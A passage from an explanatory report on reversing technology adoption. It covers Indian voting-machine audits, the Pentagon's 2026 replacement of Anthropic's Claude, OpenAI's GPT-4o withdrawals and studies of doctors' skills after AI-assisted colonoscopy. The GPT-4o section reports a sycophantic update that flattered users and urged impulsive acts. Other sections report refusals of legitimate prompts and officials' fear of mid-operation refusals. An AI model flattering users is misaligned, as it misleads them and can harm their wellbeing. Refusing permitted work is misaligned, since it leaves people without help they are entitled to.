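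0.9⁵ ≈ 59 percent

A parliamentary seat in India usually covers about seven assembly constituencies, and officials check five machines in each, or about 35 in total. If one in ten machines had been tampered with, the chance of missing the fraud would be 0.9³⁵, or about 2.5 percent. The check is therefore fairly strong against widespread tampering in a national race, but it is weak in a single assembly seat, where officials check only five machines. In 2024 the Supreme Court refused to order a return to paper ballots or a count of every slip.

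Opposition parties have kept asking for paper ballots. In October 2026 a minister from the governing Bharatiya Janata Party replied that the party would win by either method (Webindia123, *Whether ballot papers or EVMs, BJP will win*, 2026). The southern state of Karnataka, which the opposition Congress party governs, is going ahead with paper in the elections it controls. Its chief minister presented ballot papers as a way to make local elections fair (Girish, *Karnataka CM Seeks President’s Intervention to Dissolve ECI*, 2026), and the state has set aside money for ballot boxes. It plans to fill 4,681 seats on district and subdistrict councils by paper ballot in January 2027 (IANS, *ZP, TP polls in Jan 2027 using ballot papers*, 2026).

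## The Pentagon's removal of Claude

In 2026 the US Department of Defense set out to remove Claude, a large language model made by the San Francisco company Anthropic, after Anthropic refused to lift two limits on how the military could use it. Large language models are programs trained on vast amounts of text that can answer questions, summarize documents and write software. Election officials can change their equipment in the months between elections, but the department's staff were using Claude every day, some of them in a war with Iran. The removal took a little over seven months, according to an official and a contractor. The department kept using AI throughout, replacing Claude with other companies' models.

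### How Claude became part of the work

The military began using Claude in 2024, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the fullest public account of the case, describes 18 months of vetting before the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

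Claude ran on top of the Pentagon's existing software and turned large amounts of raw information into readable summaries. It did not control weapons. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, described it in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* as closer to a chatbot than a free-roaming agent. Many users reached it through another company's product, especially the defense contractor Palantir's Maven Smart System, which supplies intelligence analysis and helps with targeting. Pentagon staff also wrote a lot of software with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

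Until early 2026, Claude was the only AI model the department had authorized for classified work. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, thought Anthropic had become so embedded partly because its rivals had been slower to send engineers to work alongside their customers (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*).

### What the two sides wanted

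Anthropic's contract terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, among other uses. Among other restrictions, they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine selects and attacks people without human control. In fall 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

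Congress and the courts already limit what the military may do, and Pentagon officials did not think a supplier should add its own limits or hold a veto over operations. They also worried about whether Claude would be reliable in combat. After American forces captured Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela in January 2026, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the raid had used its AI. Anthropic called the question routine, but the Pentagon and Palantir took it as a possible threat to their access. Michael said he imagined a guardrail or a refusal interrupting the next fight and putting troops at risk. In a court declaration, he said Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits.

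Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to make lethal decisions by itself. He also thought that AI had made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a rule allowing anything lawful would protect people too little. He accepted that the military makes military decisions, said the company had never objected to a particular operation, and repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

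Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about whether the law was a sufficient limit, and about who should judge whether a lawful use was also safe. In practice, Anthropic's limits depended on the department's promise to follow them, because Anthropic could not enforce them by technical means or see how the department used Claude. The limits were therefore a smaller obstacle to operations than officials feared, and they gave Anthropic less protection against misuse than it might have wanted.

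Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Hegseth said that if Amodei refused, the department would either designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

### The order of February 27

On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave six months to agencies, like the Defense Department, that had built it into their systems. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation, which lets the department exclude a supplier when an adversary might sabotage a national security system through that supplier. O'Brien and Toropin (2026) noted in *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* that the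 government typically applies the label to foreign adversaries.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 27 | Trump orders agencies to stop using Claude |
| March 3 | Hegseth signs the designation |
| March 5 | The department's chief information officer gives units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products |
| March 26 | Judge Lin temporarily blocks the order and the designation |
| April 8 | An appeals court in Washington declines to suspend a parallel designation |
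| August 27 | Lin rules for Anthropic |
| September 10 | Michael says the move is about 90 percent complete |
| September 25 | The appeals court rules for the department |
| October 11 | Palantir's technology chief says the Pentagon has replaced Claude |

Most civilian agencies needed only hours or days to remove Claude. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access the same day, and Claude was gone from the Treasury's systems by the end of the following week. The government's lawyers later described such steps as "internal IT housekeeping, choosing amongst optional AI models." That is a fair description where Claude was one chat tool among several, since an employee who had used it to tidy up memos could open a different chatbot the next morning. The Defense Department received the same order on the same day but took until the fall to carry it out, because people there had built other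 things on top of the model.

### What slowed the removal

A person close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping the models themselves was simple. But on March 17 the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving off the products in use in Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

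In a hypothetical case, an analyst has Claude read 500 port reports each morning and list every ship's name, position and date of arrival, and a second program maps them. The replacement model reads the reports just as well, but it writes the day before the month, whereas Claude put the month first, so the map now shows a ship that docked on April 3 as having docked on March 4. The switch takes time because her team has to notice the error, rewrite the instructions and run old reports through the new model to see what else has changed.

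Two people familiar with Maven told Air Force Times in March that it used prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, and one of them said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software. Elsewhere, developers expected to lose the agents they had made to search large amounts of data. An official said staff were already doing some tasks Claude had done by hand, in programs such as Microsoft Excel.

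Security approval could take longer than any of the technical work. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement system on a military network could take 12 to 18 months. Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months.

Users also had to unlearn habits they had formed with Claude. The analyst in the example may know from experience that Claude confuses ships with similar names, so she checks the names by eye. If the new model gets names right but misreads coordinates, she may keep checking the names and miss the errors in the coordinates. Kahn, who studies how people come to trust machines too much, worried that this risk would rise slightly early in the change.

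Some of the delay was deliberate. A Pentagon technologist described colleagues as "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still building workflows with Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to do the same, betting on a settlement before the deadline. Contractors wondered whether to switch quickly to OpenAI, Google or xAI, or to leave Claude in a way that would let them return fast.

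Waiting could be a reasonable choice. Suppose a team would need 200 hours to rebuild its tools and thought a settlement had a 40 percent chance. Waiting would save it 80 hours on average, as long as it could still finish on time without a settlement. A settlement looked possible. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract that "we are very close here." Three weeks later, Lin's injunction gave optimistic teams another reason to wait. But every team that waited made it harder for the department to keep to its schedule, and individuals were under pressure to comply. One official said staff were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this."

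### Conflicting accounts of how it went

The 180 days ran out on September 1. The Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to remove Anthropic's products by that date, which was ahead of the Pentagon's own deadline, according to TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026). By then, the Pentagon seems to have been working to a somewhat later deadline than the one it had first set.

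| Who | When | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon staff and contractors, to Air Force Times | March | Claude still in use, some staff delaying, recertification likely to take months or longer |
| Emil Michael | June | About two-thirds of the transition complete |
| Emil Michael | September 10 | About 90 percent complete, Maven moved "months ago," the rest due by the end of September |
| Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief | October 11 | Claude "already" replaced, with no operational impact |

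The June figure comes from MeriTalk, the September figures from Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, and Sankar's statement from Stan (2026) in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*.

Michael's two figures imply that the work slowed down. If he gave the first in mid-June, the department had been moving about 19 percent of the total each month until then, and about 8 percent a month from then to September 10. At the slower pace, the last tenth would have taken until mid-October, a couple of weeks past his target. The figures may not measure quite the same thing, since the September one referred to classified systems. But a slowdown would make sense if the department moved the easy systems first, and it makes a finish in the first half of October more believable than one in September.

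Accounts also differ on whether users lost anything. In March an IT contractor called Claude the best model and complained that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. In September Michael said that Maven users who had seen the newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT liked them a lot better than Claude, and that Grok was much faster than both. Both men could be right, because a model that Anthropic has delivered to the military's systems does not change and can be improved only by replacing it completely. By September, users were probably comparing ChatGPT's latest versions with a Claude that was at least half a year old.

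Sankar's claim of no operational impact is harder to reconcile with what staff described in the spring. It may be true in a narrow sense, if missions went ahead while the people behind them spent more hours on spreadsheets and rebuilding. Both he and Michael had reasons to describe the change as smooth. Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic and then the search for alternatives, and Palantir sells Maven partly on the ease of switching between models. The anonymous staff also had an interest, since many liked Claude and had opposed the order. Nobody outside the dispute has published an audit like GAO's audits of the veterans' hospitals' record system, so how much money and working time the change took remains unknown.

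Not every part of the department had cut its ties with Anthropic. Lin cited April news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun to deploy Mythos, a newer Anthropic model offered for defending computer networks. Claude could therefore be gone from Palantir's systems while another part of the department used a different Anthropic product.

The department finished much sooner than Saunders's estimate suggested. Only the model inside Maven changed, which probably required less certification than a wholly new system. Within hours of the order, OpenAI announced a deal to supply classified networks. The Pentagon had also been using Claude on those networks for little more than a year, so most of the people who lost it could remember working without it. The order came from the president and set a deadline. Cedars-Sinai's doctors and the Dutch interior ministry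 made similarly forceful decisions, but people in both places went back to a method they already knew, whereas the Pentagon's staff had to learn a new tool.

### Two rulings that conflict

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. The California case concerned a 2010 procurement statute and the orders that Trump and Hegseth had posted online. The Washington case, which went directly to a federal appeals court, concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

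In the California case, Lin ruled on August 27 that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its criticism, and had denied it a hearing. The department had at first warned that Anthropic might switch off or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. After Anthropic showed that it could not access a model after delivering it, the department's lawyers argued instead that a future version might arrive "poisoned." Lin was not persuaded, partly because the department tests every new version before using it. She also thought the government had not acted as if it feared sabotage, since Hegseth had threatened days earlier to declare Anthropic essential to national security.

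The appeals court reached the opposite result on September 25, by two votes to one. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority found the designation reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an important operation to fail. This worry applies even without remote access, because a model's training can lead it to refuse a request. In 2025, a civilian version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Anthropic built a different version for national security users, and Lin found that, apart from the dispute over limits, military and intelligence customers had given only positive feedback about its performance.

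The courts disagree largely over how far judges should defer to a defense secretary. The appeals court refused to suspend the designation in April, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military technology during a war. Lin accepted that the government deserves deference on national security but held that it must still give reasons that fit the evidence. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

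The conflict had little effect on the removal. The department didn't need to prove that a supplier was dangerous in order to stop buying from it. Lin wrote that it was free to choose its AI supplier, and her orders never required it to keep Claude, so the removal continued through the five months of the injunction and after her final ruling.

The rulings mattered more to contractors. Hegseth's post had barred companies that do business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* explains that government lawyers read the designation much more narrowly in court. They said it did not stop contractors from using Claude for civilian work, or even for writing software for a national security system under a general license. A contractor that relied only on the post would have stopped using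 Claude for far more of its work than one that waited for the government's position in court.

If Anthropic eventually wins, the department would have no duty to take Claude back. By then its staff will have rebuilt their workflows around other models, and switching back would take much the same effort and expense again.

### Relying on one supplier

Michael told reporters in September that relying on one model had been a mistake, regardless of what had happened with Anthropic. He said the lead in AI changes every month, perhaps every week, so a military tied to one company could be left with a model that had fallen behind. In March he had instead stressed that the department could lose access to its only supplier in the middle of a conflict. He said leaders had a "whoa moment" when they realized this.

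The dependence also shaped the bargaining. An official who can switch suppliers next week can simply end a contract when the two sides disagree over terms. Because the department couldn't do that, it had to choose among accepting Anthropic's limits, forcing the company to comply, and spending months on a replacement while still using a product it had called a security risk. Trump's order therefore threatened Anthropic with criminal consequences if it was not "helpful" during the phase-out. Amodei had already offered that help, which suggests the threat was unnecessary, though the department could not be sure Anthropic would follow through.

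According to Sankar, the department now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, and application developers choose among them. The makers of open-weight models publish the finished model, so a customer can run its own copy and the maker can't easily take it back. An open-weight model is therefore a more dependable fallback than a second contract for a customer worried about losing access.

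Having several suppliers helps less if one cause can affect them all. Suppose each of three suppliers has a one in ten chance of becoming unavailable in a given year. If the causes are unrelated, the chance of losing all three is 0.1³, or one in a thousand. But a dispute over limits on use could affect several suppliers at once. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested on the day of Trump's order that most AI companies shared Anthropic's red lines. OpenAI had to amend its agreement soon after signing it, and Altman conceded that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy," according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Scientific American reported that the amendment added guardrails on surveillance, one of the two subjects on which the department and Anthropic had disagreed. Amodei had called the protections in OpenAI's deal "safety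 theater" in a note to his staff, for which he later apologized.

Keeping a real alternative also costs money every month. A workflow can move quickly from one model to another only if someone has already tested it on both and repeats the tests whenever either supplier releases a new version. Sankar said the ability to choose and switch models was driving Palantir's commercial growth, so customers evidently think it is worth paying for. But they then depend on Palantir's platform to switch models, and the Pentagon has not had to replace Maven.

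### What the department did not give up

The department was expanding its use of AI while it removed Claude. In July its staff were training sailors at Pearl Harbor to build AI agents, and over the summer it added Grok and ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, its platform for unclassified work. One official told Vincent that team members had to run every piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in. The official imposed this usage norm in the same months that the Pentagon was removing Claude, its most widely used model.

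Another official, however, found the government's tools inadequate and pays for a personal Claude subscription, saying that 20 minutes with it at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The official mainly complained of being unable to build agents with GenAI.mil or use it inside an email inbox, so the complaint is weak evidence of how the new models compare with Claude. But it suggests that some staff will keep measuring the department's tools against the ones it has told them to stop using.

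Giving up AI altogether would have been harder than replacing Claude. Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours. At 40 hours a week, the old method took 4,000 hours of work, a thousand times as much. He is describing his own company's product, and the true saving may be far smaller. But even if the software cut planning hours only tenfold, a commander who withdrew it would need ten times as many hours from people who still knew how to do the job by hand. Replacing Claude didn't require such people, because another model would take over the work.

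## Withdrawing AI from chatbot users and doctors

OpenAI withdrew versions of its AI model GPT-4o three times in ten months. Most users of its chatbot, ChatGPT, had been talking to that model since May 2024. The first and third withdrawals lasted, but OpenAI reversed the second for paying customers within days. Users got another model each time, as the Pentagon's staff did when they lost Claude, so nobody had to manage without AI. Some of the best evidence on how people manage without AI comes from doctors who examine the bowel with it on some days and without it on others.

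### The flattering update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that turned out to be sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the fault probably came from training. OpenAI has a model write answers, scores each answer on several measures, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a measure based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

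Suppose a user asks whether to quit his job tomorrow and open a café. An honest answer scores 8 out of 10 on the company's main measure and 4 with users, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If the main measure counts for 90 percent of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 7.6 to 6.3. If it counts for only 60 percent, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.4. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI believes the update weakened the influence of its main measure in roughly this way.

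OpenAI had tried the update on a small group of users, who liked it. The test was poorly suited to catching the fault because its measures included thumbs-up ratings. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update anyway. It later said that launching was the wrong decision.

By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. That night OpenAI changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation, which removed much of the harm. On Monday it began moving everyone back to the previous GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, but hardly any of them could have built their work around an update less than a week old.

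### The return of GPT-4o

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed eight older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o. Old conversations then opened in GPT-5. The software developer Willison (2025) was surprised that the company gave no notice period. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026).

Users protested at once, many on X under the hashtag #Keep4o. The next day Sam Altman announced, in a post that Willison reproduced, that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o. Within a week OpenAI had made it a standard option for all paying users. Altman also promised "plenty of notice" if the company ever removed it again, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*.

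*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the campaign. About 13 percent described depending on GPT-4o for work. One person called it a partner in a creative business and said losing it without notice was a huge blow. About 27 percent expressed personal attachment. Some users had given the model a name and a character, and one wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." To them, giving a new model the same instructions did not feel like bringing back the same companion.

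Having no choice also seems to have made people angrier. Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7 percent also demanded rights or a say in the decision, compared with 14.9 percent of the others. Among posts that used words such as "forced," the share was 51.6 percent, but there were only 31 of these. All the posts came from 381 accounts, so Lai's figures cover only the protesters, and we can't tell from them how many ordinary users felt the same way.

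Some people may have been angry and asked for GPT-4o back because its replacement was malfunctioning. Altman said that the part of ChatGPT that chooses a model for each question had broken on launch day and made GPT-5 seem much less intelligent than it was.

### The final retirement

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said it had brought the model back because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its warmth. It had since given newer models more personality and let users adjust their tone, and it said only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Business and education customers could keep using the model inside custom chatbots until April 3.

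The 0.1 percent figure understates the demand. With 500 million users, it would be 500,000 people. OpenAI had restored the model only for paying customers, so most users could not choose it. If one user in twenty paid, for example, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of those who could. Even so, the great majority had stopped using it.

The protests did not shrink accordingly. Wu collected 61,846 posts with the #Keep4o hashtag, made by 6,270 accounts from August 2025 to March 2026, and found that posting peaked around the February retirement. Wu used a smaller relative of GPT-4o to sort the posts into categories. Among the roughly 23,000 posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37 percent cited trust or a continuing relationship, 31 percent its style or the quality of its answers, and 28 percent the lack of an equivalent. Only 11 percent cited personalized help or a history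 of working together. People who use such a hashtag mostly want the model back, so the posts are better evidence of why people wanted it than of how many did.

OpenAI may have had another reason to retire GPT-4o, which its January announcement did not mention. In an earlier discussion of ChatGPT's safety, the company had said that GPT-5 reduced unhealthy emotional reliance compared with GPT-4o. In September 2025 it confirmed that ChatGPT might switch models partway through a sensitive or emotional conversation, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. If OpenAI's concern was justified, some of the users who found it hardest to give up GPT-4o stood to benefit most from doing so.

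### Why one withdrawal failed and two lasted

| | April 2025 | August 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI withdrew | A new update | The default model | An optional older model |
| Time in use | Less than a week | 451 days as the default | 641 days since release |
| Notice | None | None | 15 days |
| What users got instead | The previous GPT-4o | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 and other newer models |
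| Outcome | Lasted | Undone for paying users | Lasted |

The clearest difference between April and August is how long people had used the withdrawn model. In April, users went back to a version they had been using a week earlier. In August, they lost a model that some had spent more than a year learning to prompt and others had come to treat as a friend.

In both cases OpenAI could act easily because it still had the older model. A company that keeps an earlier version ready can undo a bad update in a day, but it can bring back a removed model just as fast, so it will also find it easier to give in when people protest.

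The February retirement lasted even though the protesters were as vocal as before, so weaker attachment doesn't explain it. By then, far fewer people were using the model, and OpenAI had changed its newer models to suit some of those who missed it. Fifteen days may have been short notice, but users had also had six months since the first removal to try something else. One company made all three decisions, so it is impossible to tell how much each of these changes mattered. OpenAI may also have become more willing to put up with complaints.

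### Polish doctors on days without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, which are growths that can become cancerous, and removes any they find. AI software can analyze the video live and mark suspected growths on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

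Four Polish clinics introduced AI software for colonoscopies in late 2021 as part of a trial. It switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The comparison leaves out each clinic's first 100 examinations after the change, to give doctors time to get used to the software.

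| Examinations | Number | Share with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4 percent |
| Afterwards, on days without AI | 648 | 22.4 percent |
| Afterwards, on days with AI | 734 | 25.3 percent |

The unaided rate fell by 6.0 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

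The researchers suggest that doctors who get used to AI assistance become less attentive without it. An earlier experiment found that doctors moved their eyes less when AI was marking the video. But the Polish study can't establish that AI caused the drop, because the clinics changed in other ways at the same time. Poland suspended its national screening program on January 1, 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 before the software arrived to 1,382 after it. The later patients were also slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas.

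Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, and the drop remained. But they had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and doctors at a busier clinic may have hurried. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, raises the same problem and adds that other differences between the patients probably remained. Rates also fell most at the clinics where they had been highest, as one would expect if those clinics' earlier results were partly luck.

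In 44 randomized trials that Zhou cites, doctors found adenomas in 44.7 percent of patients with AI and 36.7 percent without it. If AI had helped the Polish doctors nearly as much, and nothing else had changed, their rate with AI should have been well above the earlier 28.4 percent, but it was 25.3 percent. Either they had become so much less vigilant that the software could not make up for it, or something else, such as workload or the mix of patients, had lowered detection on days with and without AI.

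### What a clinic should compare

The Polish figures also show how a clinic could misjudge whether to keep the software. A manager who compared days with and without AI would credit it with a gain of 2.9 points, but even on days with AI, the clinic did 3.1 points worse than in the months before AI. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some randomized trials overstate the benefit of AI because the doctors in them were already used to it. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors who worked without AI in each trial had used it before.

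Whether to withdraw the software depends on whether doctors regain their unaided skill. Suppose AI caused the whole drop. If doctors returned to 28.4 percent without the software, they would find adenomas in 31 more patients per 1,000 than if they kept using it. If they stayed at 22.4 percent, they would find them in 29 fewer.

### Studies that found no loss

A Norwegian trial tested what happens after AI has gone completely. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after its removal. They counted the examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more. (Mori also worked on the Polish study.)

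| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9 percent | 39.5 percent | 36.3 percent |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3 percent | 26.7 percent | 27.2 percent |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. Without it they still did slightly better than at the start, but the difference disappeared after adjusting for the kinds of patients they saw. The experienced doctors' results hardly changed at any point.

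For all 13 doctors, the results are consistent with anything from a lasting fall of about four points to a rise of about two. A large permanent loss is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible. Several of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, and up to two years of ordinary practice may have hidden some loss. The experienced doctors also gained nothing from the software, so they had little reason to rely on it.

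Pedersen and colleagues think the two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so doctors may become less vigilant while they use AI and recover after it is withdrawn. Or doctors may do worse mainly at finding the smallest growths, which the Norwegian measure left out. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, though these are rare enough that a modest change could have gone unnoticed.

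A third group of doctors used AI for three years at a single center. Okumura and colleagues compared more than 4,700 matched examinations and found no decline in the doctors' performance without AI, according to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*. Doctors who already found many adenomas improved faster, while those who found few stayed about the same. The research team included developers of the software, and doctors may improve over three years for reasons other than AI.

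Sánchez (2026) reviewed research on AI and medical diagnosis in *Augmentation or erosion?* and rated the evidence that doctors lose unaided skill as only a signal, because it rested on the Polish study. The review did not include the Norwegian trial, which would have weakened the case further.

Zhou's unit at Stanford tried this software for three months and stopped after finding adenomas in 40.1 percent of examinations with AI and 41.8 percent without it. Stopping after three months was easy because the doctors still knew how to work without the software, and the American Gastroenterological Association had made no recommendation for or against it. The hospital is still discussing whether to bring it back.

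### Learning with AI, then working without it

Experiments outside medicine more often find that people do worse after losing AI, but most of these experiments study people who are still learning. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarizes several. Bastani and colleagues (2025) found that high-school students with unrestricted AI did better than other students in math practice, but worse when they had to work alone. A tutor that guided students without doing the work for them removed most of that harm. Shen and Tamkin (2026) had programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, and those with AI mastered less of it. Karny and colleagues (2024), however, found that AI helped people while they had it but made no difference afterwards.

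People can do worse without AI after using it only briefly. In the experiments described in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had AI help with 12 problems and then lost it went on to solve fewer problems and skip more than people who had never had help. Twelve problems are too few for people to forget arithmetic, so they had probably missed the practice or become less willing to struggle. The gap may also be exaggerated. The researchers screened out people who could not do basic fractions, but people with AI could pass by copying its answers. More people also seem to have dropped out of the group without AI, perhaps leaving the stronger ones.

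People also choose how much help to ask for, which makes some comparisons hard to interpret. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available, then alone again. In the last round, those who had asked the AI for help solved 3.42 items correctly per minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. The first group may have asked for help because they found the puzzles harder.

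The way people use AI seems to matter as well. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people played a board game with AI advice and then without it. On average, the advice did not reliably help them later, and those who had done best with it tended to do worse alone. Players who often explained their reasoning to the AI did better than people who had never used it. AI users also rated their own unaided success more highly than the others did, despite playing no better on average. People are therefore unlikely to notice on their own that they have learned less than they think.

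Other researchers found no harm. In a randomized experiment described in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), people worked out the cause of a problem with or without AI, then immediately answered questions about it unaided. Participants with less education did slightly better on the questions if they had used AI, and those with more education did no worse. The researchers did not test whether participants could solve a new problem.

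### Which skills fade, and how fast

The most consistent finding is that people who use AI for a task they have not yet mastered may learn less, sometimes within a single session. Good teaching design can prevent much of this. People's willingness to keep trying also seems to fall within minutes, though it may recover just as fast.

The evidence that people lose skills they already have is much weaker. The Polish doctors may have become less watchful within three months, but the Norwegians showed no clear loss after AI was removed, and Okumura's doctors showed none in three years. All of these doctors kept examining patients, and most did some of that work without AI, which probably helped preserve their skill. None of the studies followed doctors who used AI for every examination over many years and then lost access to it.

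An institution can also lose a skill without any of its staff forgetting it. Labor wards lost much of their ability to monitor babies by listening partly because new obstetricians had hardly practiced it in training. Suppose a clinic has 20 doctors who learned colonoscopy without AI, and each year it replaces two of them with doctors who have always had it. After five years, half of its doctors would never have worked without AI. The researchers in Norway and Poland tested only doctors who had learned before the software arrived, so we can't tell from their results how well newcomers would manage without it.

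## What made reversal costly across the cases

Some institutions gave up a technology within weeks, while others spent years and billions and still have it. The table compares the main cases but leaves out short trials of AI in colonoscopy, which a clinic could end by switching off the software. The cost of leaving covers the reversal, not the original purchase.

| Case | Time in use | Fallback | Kind of reversal | Who could decide | Who bore the cost of leaving | Outcome |
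|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedars-Sinai's ordering system | 3 months | Kept | Withdrawal | The hospital, pressed by its doctors | The hospital | Back to paper |
| Liverpool's laptops | 7 years | Kept | Withdrawal, except shared laptops | The district | The district | Phased out |
| Fresno's take-home laptops | Almost 6 years | Partly kept | Withdrawal from homes only | The district | The district and some families | Under way since 2025 |
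| Dutch voting machines | Up to 14 years | Lapsed, easy to revive | Withdrawal | Ministers, a court and parliament | Mainly municipalities | Back to paper in 19 months |
| Irish voting machines | One election, in three constituencies | Kept | Withdrawal | The cabinet | The national government | Scrapped over 4 years after the first critical report |
| Tight blood-sugar control | 8 years | Kept | Withdrawal | Each intensive care unit | Almost nobody | No clear fall in almost 4 years |
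| Continuous fetal monitoring | About 50 years | Mostly lost | Withdrawal | Each hospital and its doctors | Hospitals, in nurses' time | Hardly any change |
| Virginia's paperless voting machines | Over 10 years | Paper ballots, with new equipment | Replacement | The state board | Counties and cities | Done, the last in 59 days |
| Claude at the Pentagon | About 2 years | Not needed | Replacement | The president and defense secretary | The department | Done in about 7 months |
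| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | 15 months as the default | Not needed | Replacement | OpenAI | Users | Undone within days for paying users, lasted at the next attempt |
| Cueing in reading lessons | About 40 years | Phonics skills and books scarce | Replacement | Legislatures, districts and, in practice, teachers | States and districts | Less common, still in use |
| The VA's new record system | 2½ years before the pause | Kept at most hospitals | Replacement, by returning to the old system | The VA and Congress | The federal government | Paused for 3 years, then resumed |
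| Phoenix | Over 10 years | Lost | Replacement | The federal government | The federal government | Still in use, successor due from 2027–28 |

How long a technology has been in use is a poor guide to how hard it is to abandon. Dutch municipalities had used voting machines for up to 14 years and gave them up in 19 months, whereas Canada's government was stuck with its Phoenix payroll system within months of launching it.

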